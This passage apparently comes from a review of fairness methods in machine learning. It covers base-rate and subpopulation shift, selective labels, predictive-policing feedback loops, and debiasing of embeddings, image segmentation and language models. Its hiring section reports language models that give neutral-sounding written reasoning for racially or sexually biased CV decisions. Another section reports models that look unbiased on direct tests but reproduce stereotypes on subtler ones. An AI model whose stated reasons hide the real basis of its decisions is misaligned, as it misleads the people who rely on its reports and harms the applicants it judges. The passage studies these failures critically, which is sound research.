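The corrections so far deal with the gap between the observed distribution and the desired one. The people the model makes decisions about may also differ from the people in the training data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, imagine a hospital that trained a model on patients from 2019 and adjusted it to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023 the disease has become more common in one group, so the 2019 records describe a different population even if they were free of bias.

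### When a group's base rate changes

In the worked example, the rule "accept strong records" has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. Suppose a rival employer starts to attract people in group B who would succeed, so that only 300 of the group's next 1,000 applicants would succeed, down from 500. As before, 80% of those who would succeed have strong records, and so do 20% of those who would fail.

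The rule now accepts 240 of the 300 group B applicants who would succeed and 140 of the 700 who would fail. Its true and false positive rates are still 0.8 and 0.2, so equalized odds still holds. But group B's selection rate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, while group A's is still 0.50, so demographic parity no longer holds. The share of accepted group B applicants who would succeed has also fallen, from 80% to 63%.

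Asiaee and Aryan prove the general result. If the features of successes and of failures stay the same within each group, equalized odds carries over to the new population. The selection rate is $Tp + F(1-p)$, as before, so a change of $\Delta p$ in the base rate changes it by $(T-F)\Delta p$. Demographic parity therefore survives a change in base rates only if

$$(T_A - F_A)\,\Delta p_A = (T_B - F_B)\,\Delta p_B.$$

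If the rule has the same error rates in both groups and is better than chance, demographic parity survives only if both base rates change by the same number of percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan also say that parity survives if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this follows from their formula only when the groups' false positive rates are equal.

The reason a population changes matters as much as the size of the change. In the earlier example of bad schools, even the members of group B who would succeed were less likely to have strong records, which broke equalized odds. The theorem applies when a disease causes the symptoms a model uses, but not when changes in schooling alter how well people are prepared for a job.

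The theorem also holds only if the labels are accurate. If managers mislabel half of group B's successes, the false positive rate measured on their records falls from 0.40 to 0.31 when the rival employer arrives, although the real rate is 0.2 throughout. The measured true positive rate stays at 0.8, so equal opportunity is again less sensitive to this bias than equalized odds.

An organisation that needs demographic parity has to readjust its model. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that uses new applicants' features and groups but not their outcomes:

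1. Estimate each group's new base rate. In the example, a rule with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 now selects 38% of group B, so the base rate must be $(0.38-0.2)/(0.8-0.2) = 0.3$.
2. Update each person's estimated chance of success. For group B, it falls from 80% to 63% for strong records and from 20% to 10% for weak ones.
3. Try a range of selection rates, setting each group's threshold to produce the same rate, and keep the version with the lowest estimated error.

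In a synthetic test, the two groups' base rates swapped from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. The method reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2%. Resetting the thresholds without updating the probabilities reduced the gap to 0.023, so most of the reduction came from the thresholds. Narrowing the gap in selection rates widened the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15.

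On the Adult income data, with target base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the gap in selection rates fell from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan created the changes in base rates by resampling, which kept the features of successes and failures fixed. The tests therefore don't show how often real populations change in this way.

### How large can the new gap become?

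An engineer who cannot predict how a population will change may still be able to say how much it could change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, turn such a limit into a limit on unfairness. If only the base rates change, and group $g$'s changes by at most $B_g$, then for two groups

$$\text{new gap in selection rates} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g B_g\,|T_g - F_g|.$$

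With a change of 0.2 in group B and none in group A, the gap can grow by at most $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, and it grew by exactly that much when the rival employer arrived. The formula implies a trade-off between accuracy and a stable gap. A perfect classifier's selection rate equals the base rate, so its gap can grow by the full change, while the gap of a classifier that accepts people at random doesn't grow.

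A second bound applies when the population's features change but the chance of success for people with the same features does not. For each group, it adds $\sqrt{s_g(1-s_g)V_g}$, where $s_g$ is the old selection rate and $V_g$ is the variance, over the old population, of the ratio between the new and old shares of people with given features. When bad schools cut group B's share of strong records from 50% to 20%, the ratio is 0.4 for strong records and 1.6 for weak ones, so $V_B = 0.36$. The bound on the gap is then 0.3, which again equals the actual gap.

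In real cases, the bounds usually overestimate the change in the gap, because they add up the groups' changes even if both selection rates move in the same direction and the gap stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested them on 1.6 million US census records, using classifiers that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and comparing women with men. Between 2014 and 2018, the main change within states was in the share of high earners. The first bound overestimated the growth in the gap but gave the right order of magnitude. Between states, features differed more, and the second bound was useful only for some thresholds. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold if the population changes by more than the limit the engineer chose.

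### When the groups' shares change

The mix of groups in a population may also change, even if nothing changes within any group. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) asked whether enforcing a fairness constraint on the training data improves accuracy in the new population. They began with a constraint that requires equal error rates across groups.

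Suppose ordinary training gives an error of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, while constrained training gives 18% in both. These invented figures lead to the following overall errors:

| Majority's share of the population | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 18% |
| 60% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |

The constraint helps only if the majority's share falls below 60%, so it may do more harm than good if the training data slightly underrepresent the minority.

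The constraint works much better if the best rule for the new population has equal error rates across groups. Changing the mix of groups doesn't change the overall error of any rule that meets the constraint. The best such rule on the training data is therefore also the best such rule in the new population, so the constraint recovers the ideal rule however distorted the groups' shares were.

Equalized odds needs a further condition because it makes the groups' error rates equal only among people with the same label, so the overall error can still depend on the share of positive labels. Maity and colleagues prove that the constraint recovers the ideal rule if that share is the same in training and use, and that a limited difference can also be harmless. In the worked example, removing four-fifths of group B's successes lowered the overall share of successes only from 50% to 44%, and the same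 rule remained the best. A larger difference can make the constrained model worse than an unconstrained one, even if the ideal rule satisfies equalized odds.

The researchers tested this on COMPAS, with four groups defined by sex and race. They trained the models on the original mix of groups, then tested them on that mix and on a sample with four equally large groups and the original share of reoffenders. Averaged over 100 random splits, requiring equalized odds raised accuracy on the balanced sample from 63.4% to 65.2% and lowered it on the original mix from 66.8% to 66.0%. A court's actual defendants may look more like the original mix, where the constraint lowered accuracy. An engineer who knows each group's share of the new population could reweight the groups directly, so the constraint is more useful when nobody knows those shares.

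*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability under changes in the population's mix of groups. A model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another selects 60% of people overall if the groups are equally large, but only 44% if the second group makes up 90% of the population. The overall selection rate is the same for every mix exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. By the same argument, equal opportunity corresponds to a constant overall true positive rate.

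Their method also keeps the overall rate near a chosen target across a range of group shares. It trains classifiers on versions of the data reweighted to different group shares, then averages their predictions, using weights that hold the rate near the target while keeping an upper limit on the error low.

On Adult and COMPAS, the method kept the rate closer to the target than any alternative tested, but it lost the most accuracy under demographic parity on Adult. Taturyan and colleagues also trained models on Californian census data and applied them to 11 other states. Their method again stayed closest to the target, while two conventional fairness methods fell below it in states with more White residents. The rate under their method still varied somewhat because the states differed in more than their racial mix. The guarantee for demographic parity assumes that features and outcomes within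 each group stay the same, so it does not cover the rival employer's effect on group B.

If the changes are predictable, retraining can anticipate them. Almuzaini, Pennock and colleagues (2022), in *ABCinML*, forecast the next batch's share of each combination of group and label by averaging recent batches. They calculate Kamiran and Calders's weights from the forecast, blend them with the weights for the current data, and retrain. They report promising results on several real datasets, but a moving average lags behind a steady trend. If women's share of applicants has risen from 40% to 42% to 44%, the average forecasts 42%, but the next share is likely to be about 46%, so the current 44% would be a closer forecast.

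### When past decisions selected the training data

A lender trains a model on past borrowers but applies it to everyone who asks for a loan, so the two populations differ from the first day of use. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can satisfy equal opportunity among borrowers and still be unfair to applicants.

Suppose the applicants in the worked example want loans and "success" means repayment. The bank lent to everyone in group A and to all of group B's strong applicants, but to only a random fifth of group B's weak applicants.

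| Group | Record | Applicants who would repay | Borrowers who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| A | Weak | 300 | 300 |
| B | Strong | 400 | 400 |
| B | Weak | 100 | 20 |

Every label is correct, and so is the recorded repayment rate for each kind of applicant. A rule that accepts only strong applicants would select 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay. Among past borrowers, however, the rule selects 80% of those who repaid in group A and 95% (400 of 420) in group B, so it seems to favour group B.

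An engineer who requires equal opportunity on these records will therefore make the rule stricter for group B. Rejecting 16% of the group's strong applicants at random does this with the fewest recorded mistakes and lowers the rate among borrowers to 336/420, or 80%. Among all applicants who would repay, the rule now accepts only 336 of 500 in group B, or 67%, compared with 80% in group A, so the correction has made the rule unfair to group B.

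Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The bank lent to weak applicants in group A but rarely to those in group B, so its records lack most of group B's weak applicants who would have repaid. The group B borrowers who did repay are mostly people whose ability to repay was obvious. A threshold that finds most of them will miss a larger share of all the good applicants in group B.

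In the clearest case, past lenders favoured people with high scores in one group and people with low scores in the other. Kallus and Zhou prove that the adjusted model then cannot favour the group that faced stricter screening, and usually harms it. More often, lenders prefer high scores in both groups but are stricter with one. The adjusted model then harms that group within a range of thresholds where screening has distorted its measured true positive rate more than the other group's. In Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan data, this range included every adjusted rule with a true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 on the training data. If the bank had chosen borrowers from group B at random, this unfairness would not have appeared.

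Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which let police stop and search people in the street on reasonable suspicion. Police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They adjusted it so that police would target the same share of innocent people in each racial group, then estimated what would happen if police used the model across the whole city.

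| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |

The citywide figures are estimates, because nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the city's residents by race and police precinct. They assumed that the people police had stopped resembled other residents of the same race and precinct in every other feature the model used. Those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, so the assumption is doubtful. The experiment is good evidence that rates that are equal in the stop records can be unequal across the city, but weaker evidence about the size of the gaps.

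The same kind of reweighting can correct the bank's model. If each weak borrower in group B counts five times, the 20 who repaid count as 100, and the measured true positive rate returns to 80%. The bank needs the rejected applicants' files to calculate these weights, and the weights fail if loan officers relied on information outside the files, as explained earlier.

### When decisions determine the next training data

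A model's decisions can widen the gap by influencing what people record next. If an employer's classifier rejects everyone in group B, the employer never learns how those applicants would have performed, so retraining on new records cannot correct the mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five types of feedback loop and mentions voice assistants that work much better for native speakers than for others. If poorly served speakers stop using them, later recordings will contain even fewer of their voices.

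*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how such a loop affects police patrols. The model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn containing a ball for each recorded crime, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. The ball is then put back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

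Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to A on 48% of days. But new records depend on where the officer goes as well as on crime. With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the odds that the next new ball is red are

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} \times \frac{0.10}{0.11}.$$

These odds are always lower than the current odds of drawing a red ball, so A's share tends to shrink. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. If the crime rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random value whose average is the split in the original records, so more patrols do not correct an initial bias.

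Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because these reports don't require a patrol, but they don't remove it. If the crime rates are 10% and 20%, and reported and discovered crimes count equally, A's share settles at 27% when it should be 33%.

The police can correct the data on discovered crimes by discarding some of the records. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, they keep records of only 10% of the crimes found there and 90% of those found in B. Records from the two neighbourhoods then accumulate in proportion to their crime rates, regardless of how patrols are currently divided. Discarding records serves the same purpose as the weights for selective labels.

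Ensign and colleagues tested the remedy on data from Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, they calculated that the first should get 56.7% of patrols. With only discovered crimes as input, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol there, while the corrected one came close to that share. They also ran year-long simulations of PredPol, a program then in use in Los Angeles and other cities. Its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right rates. After they filtered its input in the same way, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

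*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a similar loop in simulations of Baltimore, where police were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day.

The remedy corrects for where police go but not for what they record there. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crimes and residents report them at rates that match the true crime rates. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime but officers record twice as many offences per visit in one, the corrected system will still send two-thirds of patrols there.

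## Do the methods work for images, text and language models?

Most of the corrections described so far start from a table with one column for the group and another for the label. A photograph or an application essay has no such columns. A neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and learns which combinations predict the label. An engineer cannot remove information about a person's sex by deleting one number, because traces of it are spread across many of them.

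Language models raise two more problems. They first learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, so there is no single label to correct. The desired distribution is also hard to state. For example, it is unclear whether the nurses in a model's stories should be women as often as real nurses are, as often as they would be in a fairer world, or half the time.

### How embeddings pass on label bias

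In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) work out how much label bias a model inherits from an embedding. They audit the model by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application from a woman's to a man's and measuring how much the predicted score rises.

Suppose past assessors added $\beta_m$ points on average to men's scores and $\beta_f$ to women's, and the error depended on nothing else about the applicant. A model trained on those scores predicts the true score plus the average error among people with similar embeddings. If the embedding suggests that an applicant is male with probability $\pi$, that average is $\pi\beta_m + (1-\pi)\beta_f$. Changing the application raises $\pi$ from $\pi_f$ to $\pi_m$, so

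$$\text{rise with biased scores} = \text{rise with true scores} + (\beta_m - \beta_f)(\pi_m - \pi_f).$$

If the embedding contains no information about gender, the last term is zero and everyone's prediction shifts by the same amount. This doesn't change who is admitted when a university has a fixed number of places. If the embedding reveals gender perfectly, the model reproduces the assessors' bias in full.

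Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as true, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points each on average. A classifier predicting gender from standard text embeddings scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference $\pi_m - \pi_f$ was 0.91, so at the highest level of bias the model reproduced about 4.6 of the 5 points that separated the groups. When it selected the top 20% of applicants, almost none of them were women.

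Three familiar remedies were less successful than they look:

- Replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones lowered the score for predicting gender only to 0.813, because subtler patterns in the writing remained.
- Removing everything in the embedding that is correlated with gender has the same aim as adversarial training. It pushes the model towards equal admission rates, which is a mistake if one group is better qualified.
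- Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application resembles the method of Grabowicz and colleagues. It makes the audit gap zero by construction. But a model trained on the true scores had favoured women by 0.64 points, apparently because gender stood in for relevant qualities that the embedding missed. Averaging discarded that information and penalised qualified women.

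Isley and colleagues propose starting with relevant information instead of removing irrelevant information. They worked with the admissions staff to list 396 features, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a referee's endorsement, then used a language model to extract them from each application into what they call a rubric embedding. It contained little information about gender (0.617), and models trained on it showed almost no audit bias at any level of label bias. These models also selected the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Models trained on ordinary embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately but the true scores less accurately.

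The test probably overstates how well the rubric works, because the officers whose scores served as the truth also helped write the rubric. The rubric still selected better students than ordinary embeddings when the researchers instead used students' first-year grades in quantitative courses as the truth, which partly addresses this concern.

More seriously, the rubric protects only against bias tied to group membership itself. Isley and colleagues also raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric lists those subjects, so the model learned to reward them. The audit still showed almost no bias, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the boost grew, eventually below that of classes chosen with ordinary embeddings.

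### Biased outlines in images

In image segmentation, the label is an outline that marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests ways to correct for wrong outlines, going beyond the search for them described earlier. The researchers shrank the outlines on some photographs of women's faces and left the men's unchanged. They scored each model by overlap, which is the area inside both the predicted and reference outlines as a percentage of the area inside at least one of them.

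As the share of altered women's outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the biased outlines but widened from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones. The network's internal features for men and women also moved further apart as the bias grew, because group membership had become more useful for predicting the labels.

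The proposed correction uses this separation. The network learns each group's style of outlining during training, then applies the style of a reference group, here men, to everyone when making predictions. The table compares this correction with three standard methods when half of the women's outlines were too small. The table also covers skin lesions, where the researchers used looser outlines by other annotators for half of the images of darker skin.

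| Method | Faces: average overlap | Faces: gap | Skin: average overlap | Skin: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.1 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 | 5.6 | 79.6 | 13.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 93.0 | 5.7 | 79.8 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 13.9 |
| Reference group's style | 96.8 | 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.7 |

When all the women's outlines were too small, the new method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. The paper's claim that conventional methods fail under label bias is true for faces but too strong for skin lesions, where those methods narrowed the gap by about 30% but lowered overlap by roughly two points. On a third dataset, of cell images, the new method beat the penalties only when it selected the reference group automatically, and then only slightly.

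The correction depends on knowing which group has the better outlines. The automatic version picks as its reference the group on which the network makes smaller errors early in training, but that group may simply be easier to outline. If every group's outlines are biased, the method reproduces the reference group's bias.

A large pretrained model might supply evidence about which labels are right. In *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use one in place of a clean sample. They start by favouring training examples that the current classifier gets wrong but whose labels the pretrained model rates as plausible. They warn that the pretrained model may carry the same prejudice as the labels, and add a correction based on comparing the groups. The pretrained model is only partly independent of the labels it is meant to check, because it learned from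 photographs and captions produced by the same society.

### Ways to change a language model

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on examples of good answers, and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Each stage offers a place to intervene:

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data | Adds copies of texts with the group swapped | What people write about one group should be equally likely for the other |
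| Balancing and filtering | Changes the shares of texts about each group, or removes some | The remaining texts describe each group fairly |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on a small set of chosen answers | The chosen answers are the desired ones |
| Preference training | Makes preferred answers more likely | The preferences are unbiased |
| Instructions at use | Leaves the training alone and adds text to the question | The model can tell when group membership should not matter |

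Suppose 90 of 100 sentences about engineers use "he" and 10 use "she". Adding a copy of each sentence with the gender swapped gives 100 of each, so gender no longer predicts the profession. Kamiran and Calders's weights similarly make group and label independent, but swapping makes gender independent of every other word, including words with a real link to gender. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) explains that simple swaps ignore social context and may match real text poorly, which can damage a model's command of language. It instead uses a large language model to write richer contexts, and filters out poor examples. In its tests, this reduced bias without that damage.

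Preference training is another source of label bias. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports racial and gender bias in reward models trained on various open datasets, and links the patterns of bias to the data used. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models match the opinions of some demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

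An average can hide such bias, as it did when pymetrics' positions were pooled. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models gave higher scores to answers that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but also to answers that followed stereotypes of gender and profession. The total was close to zero because the two tendencies offset each other.

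*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) comes closest to stating a desired distribution for free text. It reports that standard reinforcement learning perpetuates a model's bias, and proposes equalising the average reward across pairs of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned. The researchers assembled about 2,500 pairs and labelled each by whether the group should affect the correct answer. A person's sex might matter in a medical question, for example, but not in a request to improve a CV. The method made answers more consistent across groups without reducing their quality. People still have to decide, case by case, which differences are legitimate.

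### Do instructions work better than training?

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of instruction with four kinds of training. It uses two sets of tests. The questions in the first set don't give enough information to answer. For instance, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model must say which is productive. The second set consists of longer conversations. The table averages the results for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Higher scores mean less bias.

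| Method | Short questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58% | 69% |
| Instruction: warn about bias | 66% | 91% |
| Instruction: reason step by step to avoid bias | 81% | 95% |
| Instruction: review the first answer | 75% | 87% |
| Instruction: rewrite the question | 88% | 76% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 56% | 74% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 62% | 74% |
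| Subtracting a "bias" change from the weights | 83% | 74% |
| Training for both helpfulness and safety | 44% | 60% |

Instructions generally did better than training methods. The only training method that did well on short questions first trains a copy of the model to be biased, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. But it lowered two models' accuracy on a test of causal reasoning by 34 percentage points. Instructions also need no access to the weights. By contrast, *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that preference training with human feedback typically occupies several graphics processors for days, even for a model with 7 billion parameters.

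The scoring on the short questions makes these results harder to interpret. The correct answer is that nobody can tell who is productive, but Xu and colleagues also count any answer that goes against the stereotype as free of bias. A model that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100%, and one that chose between the two people at random would score 50%. In some of the training data, the preferred answer also goes against the stereotype. For a prompt about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred continuation describes a young woman and the rejected one an older white man. Training on such pairs can replace one stereotype with its opposite.

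### Hiring tests with realistic details

Recruiters now also use language models to read CVs. One fairness requirement is that two CVs that differ only in signs of race or sex should get the same decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed earlier findings that instructions against discrimination work in simple tests. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, although every prompt still told the model not to discriminate. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

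Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because the models also responded to membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university. Their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' internal numbers, called activations:

1. Run the model on texts about each of two groups and average the activations.
2. Use the difference between the averages, after rescaling, as the direction that represents group membership.
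3. Whenever the model reads a CV, move its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the groups.

This reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by up to 3.7% for others. The researchers found the directions using short artificial texts and tested them on real CVs, which gives better evidence than a test on similar prompts would. But an employer that can use a closed model only through a vendor's interface cannot edit its activations.

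The direction of the bias has also changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, much like the employers in earlier field experiments. A 2024 OpenAI model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 one showed no racial gap. A developer therefore cannot apply a fixed correction on the assumption that a model has the same bias as its historical training text.

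*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job adverts with assertive language lowered six models' ratings of female candidates. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group. Most real CVs lack such a label, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

Like the audit of the admissions model, all these tests would miss a model that gives too much weight to qualifications more common in one group.

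### Bias that obvious tests miss

A language model may avoid prejudice only when the test for it is obvious. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to follow human values appeared unbiased when asked directly about race but often showed stereotypes in word association tasks. The training increased this hidden bias. When a word such as "black" could refer to a colour or a race, the trained models represented race less in their early layers, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. Making the models represent race more strongly reduced the bias.

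Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, which seems to contradict this, but their task was different. A hiring decision should be the same whatever the applicant's race, so removing that information helps. In a word association task, a model must detect that race is involved before it can avoid a stereotype.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks. A model may refuse to choose when asked whether a Brahmin or a member of the lower-status Chamar caste should lead a temple committee, but it picks the Brahmin when asked to complete a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred". The models refused 8.7% of prompts that linked a caste with something negative but only 1.0% of those that linked a caste with something positive.

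Kumar and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that models resist stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones. Most models failed the obvious test too. When asked to decide directly between groups, the models refused just 16% of prompts and chose the stereotyped option in 98% of their answers, compared with 82% on the subtler task of completing sentences. A model's apparent bias did depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotyped option in 100% of its answers on direct decisions and 57% on sentence completion. Some of the "stereotyped" answers may also be accurate reports of what people have believed, since the prompt is about who was considered pure, not who is.

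### Language models for tabular decisions

Companies can also ask a language model to make the kind of decision that conventional classifiers make, by writing out each row of a table as a sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared the two approaches on six tasks from three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and a set of credit records. On the conventional side, they combined eight bias-reduction methods with four types of model. On the other, they gave GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled examples in each prompt and tried eight ways of choosing or altering the examples, such as balancing the groups. They repeated everything on three random splits. These are averages over the eight methods on each side:

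| Task | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, language model | Selection gap, conventional | Selection gap, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 83.4% | 78.5% | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| COMPAS, by race | 64.0% | 59.0% | 0.116 | 0.389 |
| Credit, by sex | 81.0% | 66.9% | 0.012 | 0.037 |

Across the six tasks, conventional methods were significantly better on fairness in 13 of 18 comparisons and on predictive performance in 20 of 24. Li and colleagues also tested four stronger models, including GPT-5, but only on the Adult dataset, and the overall result did not change.

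The language model, GPT-4o-mini, was also biased when the prompt contained no examples. Its selection rates on COMPAS differed by 61 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 29 points for uncorrected conventional models trained on the records.

Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, and Li and colleagues trace much of the difference to artificially balanced test sets. On Adult, moving from a balanced test set to a random one more than doubled the average gap in selection rates. Part of this increase would appear even with a perfect predictor, because balancing gives every group the same base rate, while a random sample keeps the real differences between groups. Each test set also had only 512 people, and a random sample of that size contains few high earners from minority groups, so the true positive rate for those groups is hard to measure.

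Sixteen examples are far fewer than the conventional models received, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models on all the training data, which greatly improved the results. The fine-tuned models were significantly better than conventional methods in 9 of 24 performance comparisons but in none of the 18 fairness comparisons. Each run cost about $8 and took about an hour. Correcting the training data before fine-tuning cut the gap in selection rates by about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 2%, so methods designed for tabular data can also help a language model.

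This comparison is a good reason to try conventional methods first for ordinary tabular decisions. It is weaker evidence of how newer models would perform, because developers have since released much stronger ones. It also measures accuracy against the recorded labels, so it doesn't show which approach would better recover the true outcomes.
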